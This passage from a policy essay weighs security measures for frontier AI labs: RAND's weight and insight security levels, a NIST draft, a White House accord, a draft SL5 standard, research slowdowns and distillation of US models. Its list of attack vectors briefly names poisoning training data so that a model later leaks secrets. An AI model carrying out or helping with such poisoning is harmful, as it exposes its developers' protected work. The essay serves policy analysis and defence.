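Institute for Progress (2025) put its market-failure argument to the government while officials were preparing the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan calls for high-security data centres for the military and intelligence agencies, able to withstand attacks by the most capable states, and for new technical standards for these centres. This passage concerns the government's own use of AI, and it does not oblige commercial labs to protect their weights to the same standard. The plan also proposed a centre for sharing information about AI-related threats, according to Converge Digest's *America's AI Action Plan Prioritizes Infrastructure and Semiconductor Revitalization*. A year later, Gekker and colleagues were still recommending a dedicated body of this kind for AI security.

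NIST followed in July 2026 with a draft, SP 800-239, titled *AI Data Center Security Analysis*. In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) name model theft, insiders and state-sponsored attackers among the threats. They recommend confidential computing and note that some high-security centres can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves. However, the draft covers only the computing environment. It leaves the building, supply chain and staff to a separate effort, though RAND's experts saw states as especially hard to stop in those areas.

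The draft is voluntary for companies and does not define levels of protection like RAND's. It may become binding for some companies later. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of federal contracts. NIST is also looking at more demanding standards. It scheduled talks on the SL5 Task Force's design and on a RAND standard for SL3 for a workshop in July 2026 (NIST, 2026).

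The White House accord of September 2026, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, involves the companies more directly. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making it binding. In December the administration's AI task force met the companies and gave them until 31 December 2026 to hire outside auditors, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

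None of these commitments, as reported, is specifically about theft by states. An audit of how a company controls its models might cover the protection of weights, or only how the models behave. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors, though Desai's firm sells such assessments. The accord could begin to do what IFP wanted from its zones if the January standards require a stated level of weight security and tests by people who know how states attack. If they require only that each company have a security policy, an auditor could approve a lab that a foreign intelligence service had already broken into.

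## The objection that strong security slows research

The government could pay for secure buildings and screen a lab's staff, but researchers would still have to work under the security rules. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that SL4 demands "significantly more compromises on productivity, convenience, and efficiency" than the levels below it. Critics can object that these compromises slow a lab's work, that secrecy harms research elsewhere, and that foreign rivals will catch up even if they steal nothing.

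### Working beside the weights

Two of the measures that RAND's experts disagreed about would slow research directly. One would cut access to the weights to the low tens of people, and the other would limit output. Researchers learn about a model by fine-tuning it, altering it and recording what happens inside it. If only 20 people may do that, everyone else has to wait for one of them, and an output limit can hold back the large recordings these experiments produce.

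RAND answers that copy-resistant interfaces can greatly ease the trade-off between security and productivity. Someone fine-tuning a model, for example, only needs to supply training examples and query the result, so a lab could sharply cut direct access while many more people kept using the model. RAND's requirements for research also focus on work with large trained models, so they mostly don't affect experiments on small ones.

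The lab would still have to decide which restrictions to accept. The experts agreed more about which measures belong at each level than about which contribute most to security, so a lab that wants to limit the burden on its researchers can't easily tell which rule it could safely drop.

The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires code inside the weight enclaves to be tested and signed, and it bans interactive coding there. Both rules apply even to mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. Researchers in that field often write a few lines of code, look at the result and then decide what to try next. Under the draft, each new piece of code would need approval before it ran.

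An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an investigation takes 30 rounds of writing code and looking at the result, at 10 minutes a round, or 5 hours in all. If testing and signing add 2 hours to every round, the investigation takes

30 × 130 minutes = 3,900 minutes = 65 hours.

The lab could win back most of that time by approving a general analysis tool in advance, so that researchers usually need to change only its settings. If the tool is enough for 27 of the 30 rounds, the total falls to

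27 × 10 + 3 × 130 = 660 minutes = 11 hours.

How much strong security slows research therefore depends heavily on how much of the work a lab can foresee, and new research is harder to foresee. A more flexible tool also gives an attacker more ways to misuse it.

Other rules would affect everyone on the air-gapped network, including people who never use an enclave. They could access the network only from hardened rooms without wireless devices. Anyone without the highest of five internal clearances would need an escort in those rooms at all times. Datasets, code and images from outside would stay in a separate area until software had screened them, and people would review whatever the software flagged.

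The draft could also limit the size of the models a company can train. Chips exchange updates constantly during ordinary training, which is difficult between enclaves in different buildings if large transfers have to travel on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that several sites could instead train by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and exchange updates once a day on such media. They leave open whether anyone can secure long-distance links well enough against a state. If neither approach works, a company with electrical power at several sites could not combine them to train one protected model.

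Thiergart and colleagues limit this slowdown by applying the enclave rules only to "covered" models, whose capabilities pass a threshold that the company sets. Outside the enclaves, researchers can prototype quickly and run code that humans have not fully reviewed. This answers the objection well for much of a lab's work, but less well for safety research, because the models whose internal workings most need study are likely to be under the strictest rules.

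### Guarding ideas as well as weights

Special rules for a few models do little to protect the ideas behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew on the views of 20 experts for a framework to protect such ideas, which RAND published in July 2026. It covers methods for training a model, improving it after the main training run, and running it more cheaply or effectively.

The framework lists 44 attack vectors, of which 38 come from RAND's work on weights. The six new ones are:

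- surveillance from outside a building;
- surveillance from inside it;
- looking over someone's shoulder;
- former employees who take their knowledge elsewhere;
- drawing secrets out of people in apparently innocent conversation;
- poisoning training data so that a model later leaks information.

All but the last work because people can see, hear or remember an idea. A company can keep its weights on a few servers, but the same training method may exist in code, a slide deck, chat messages and the heads of everyone who worked on it. The most valuable ideas are not necessarily the hardest to steal. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the attention mechanism at the core of modern language models is compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Other ideas become visible once a product is on sale. Rivals could easily notice and imitate the concept of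 a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering.

The framework therefore relies mainly on compartmentalisation, dividing secrets among groups so that no single person or break-in exposes them all. Its five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) correspond to the same attacker classes as the levels for weights. The table lists some changes that researchers would notice.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Changes for researchers |
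|---|---|---|
| **ISL1** | Amateurs | Very few beyond ordinary security |
| **ISL2** | Professional opportunists | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it |
| **ISL3** | Crime syndicates and insiders | Formal compartments with code names; no personal devices for AI research; spot checks |
| **ISL4** | Standard operations by leading states | Review of papers and social media; approval for foreign travel; remote work only from approved fixed sites; searches on leaving secure areas |
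| **ISL5** | Top-priority operations by leading states | No remote work on protected ideas; discussion only in secure areas; tighter travel limits; government-style clearances; possibly housing on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL1 and ISL2 to impose little burden, ISL3 to impose a noticeable one, and ISL4 and ISL5 to fundamentally change how a company operates. They also expect protecting ideas to conflict with productivity more than protecting weights does. At ISL5, nobody with access to one of the most sensitive compartments may work in another. They acknowledge that this restriction is particularly hard in AI research, where people often need to combine ideas from several areas.

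Publishing would suffer most at the top security levels. The experts worried about what employees give away in talks and casual conversation, and the framework treats draft papers, poster sessions and conference dinners as possible leaks. At ISL4, researchers can still publish, but the company first reviews anything that might involve a sensitive subject. At ISL5, they cannot present a protected idea at a conference or discuss it with a colleague outside a secure area. Access would also be limited to people cleared by a single country, which could exclude the lab's foreign researchers.

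The more ideas a company protects, the more science this would remove from public view. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' framework leaves companies to decide which ideas to protect by weighing an idea's potential for harm, the chance that someone else will soon discover it, and the wider effects on competition and the pace of AI development. They note that a technique for better medical reasoning has very different implications from one that makes it easier to build weapons of mass destruction.

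A company can also protect its weights much more strongly than its ideas. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a lab that aims for SL4 for its weights but only ISL2 for its insights. Such a lab could keep publishing while making its models much harder to steal. This is a strong reply to the claim that weight security ends open science. It works less well for the SL5 Task Force's plans, because Thiergart and colleagues also want to protect research that would help an adversary build a comparable model.

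### Critics of keeping AI in few hands

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a broader case for openness in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They oppose "nonproliferation", by which they mean policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Their examples include export controls, licences to build or distribute powerful models, and bans on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

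They argue that such policies reduce competition and make many products depend on the same few models, so that one flaw can affect them all, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They add that if only a few companies have the expertise to build leading models, only those companies' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs. They also fear that relying on nonproliferation diverts attention from defences that would still work after a dangerous capability had spread.

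None of this is an argument against a company guarding weights it has already decided to keep private. Narayanan and Kapoor mention stolen weights as one of the shocks society should be ready to withstand, which is compatible with trying to prevent the theft. Their points about safety research and competition can be extended to lab security, but they are somewhat weaker there.

Outside scientists cannot inspect the weights of a proprietary model even when its security is poor, so better security reduces their access only if the company would otherwise have let them in. SL5 could hinder visiting academics, because they would need vetting or an escort and would face the same delays over code as the staff. A company could reduce this burden by letting outsiders use approved tools inside an enclave.

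The effect on competition depends on who has to comply. RAND's SL4 calls for a larger security team than SL3, with the skills to find zero-days itself, and a large company can afford such a team much more easily than a small one. A rule that required every developer to have one would therefore favour the largest. A rule that covered only the most dangerous models would affect few small companies, because few of them could afford to train such a model.

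Kapoor and Narayanan come closer to lab security in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they ask whether supporters of extraordinary government measures would restrict AI researchers' movement between countries. RAND's ISL5 does include travel restrictions, but a company would impose them on its own staff to protect its most sensitive ideas.

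The same essay describes how the US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. The government eventually lifted the restrictions, partly because of court rulings, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The comparison is a useful warning against controlling what researchers publish, but it applies less to protecting private weights, since preventing a theft does not stop anyone from publishing their own work.

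In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner objects to the more specific goal of keeping dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists indefinitely. The best models cost more and more to train, but the cost of matching any given level of performance falls quickly. Toner writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a good gaming chip a couple of years later. She argues that controls would have to become ever more invasive to keep up, and would still fail.

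Toner would use the delay before a capability spreads to prepare for it, and the essay calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their cyber defences, for example, or invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner is open to locking down weights as part of a broader strategy and supports limited measures that lengthen the delay. By Toner's reasoning, a lab that prevents a theft gives society more time, and the benefit depends on how well society uses it.

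### Whether rivals need the weights

Even a lab with perfectly secure weights reveals some information about its model each time the model answers a customer. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that China-based AI companies were distilling US frontier models (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*). They called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*).

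Distillation needs only a model's answers. RAND included a limit on queries per account from SL3 upwards, but a distiller can spread its questions over many accounts. Fedasiuk (2026) adds in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI* that a ban on distillation would be unenforceable because even legitimate customers can turn a model's answers into training data.

Fedasiuk also describes a case from July 2026, when the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of building a sophisticated platform to copy Anthropic's Fable model without being detected. Moonshot had just released its Kimi K3 model with open weights. If the accusation is right and K3 benefited from the copying, anyone can now download a model with some of the abilities of a closed American one.

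Chinese companies are also making their own progress. Fedasiuk attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and credits Moonshot with its own method for coordinating groups of AI agents. On this view, ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. A sceptic could reasonably say the same of preventing weight theft.

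Distillation is a poorer substitute for theft than this argument implies. Someone distilling a model needs another model to train and the computers to train it, and captures only abilities that show up in the answers they collect. A thief with the weights has the whole model at once, including abilities that the developer's safeguards normally hold back. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the weights can also reveal some of the methods used to develop the model.

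The difference is greatest for models that a company never releases, such as the AI systems that do research inside the company, which Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind, because outsiders cannot query them. A rival would have to break in or recruit an insider, either to take the weights or to collect enough of the model's output for distillation, and the draft standard protects both. The futility argument is therefore weak for these models, though it is strong for models on public sale, whose abilities rivals can partly copy by querying them.

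### How much is known about the costs and benefits

Much of the dispute turns on three quantities: how much speed security costs, how long a stolen model stays valuable, and how far behind the rivals are. An invented example shows how they interact. Suppose a lab is 8 months ahead of its closest foreign rival, and that strong security would slow its research by 10 percent. Over a year, the lab would lose 1.2 months of its lead. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, security protects more of it than it costs only if it lowers the yearly chance of theft by more than

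1.2 ÷ 8 = 15 percentage points.

With a lead of only 3 months, the threshold rises to 40 points. The calculation leaves out other harms from theft, such as terrorists using the model, so it understates the case for security. But it shows why people who think rivals are close behind tend to believe strict security is not worth slowing research for.

Neither of RAND's reports measures how much strong security would slow research. In the 2024 report, experts' estimates of what the strictest measures would cost varied widely. The 2026 study describes the burden at each security level but doesn't quantify it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts who stressed the need for security and those who stressed its expense generally agreed that it was both necessary and expensive. They disagreed over whether a particular company's secrets were worth the disruption, which is hard to settle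 without knowing how large the disruption would be.

There is better evidence on how quickly a model becomes cheaper to reproduce. For language models from 2012 to 2023, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a model takes $100 million of computing to train and this trend continues, the cost of matching it after 24 months is

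$100 million × (1/2)^(24/8) = $12.5 million,

even if chips do not get any cheaper. This supports Toner's point that weight security can only delay the spread of a capability. But it does not directly show how long a stolen model stays valuable to a state. A state can afford the $100 million anyway and gains time from the theft. If the stolen model can do AI research, it may also speed up the work on its successors, so the benefit could last long after the model itself is out of date.

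Estimates of how close China is to the United States in AI differ considerably. In June 2026 David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, put the American lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in quality, while others told Axios that China still lacked the chips and data to compete at the frontier. Kapoor and Narayanan think adversaries can match frontier capabilities within months.

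Comparisons of public models also leave out the models that either side has not released. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, told Axios that China might well have very good unreleased models, and American labs can hold models back too. A small gap also doesn't prove that security is pointless. If Chinese companies have kept up partly by distilling American models, the gap would be wider without distillation, and a lab that stopped both distillation and theft would have a longer lead to protect.
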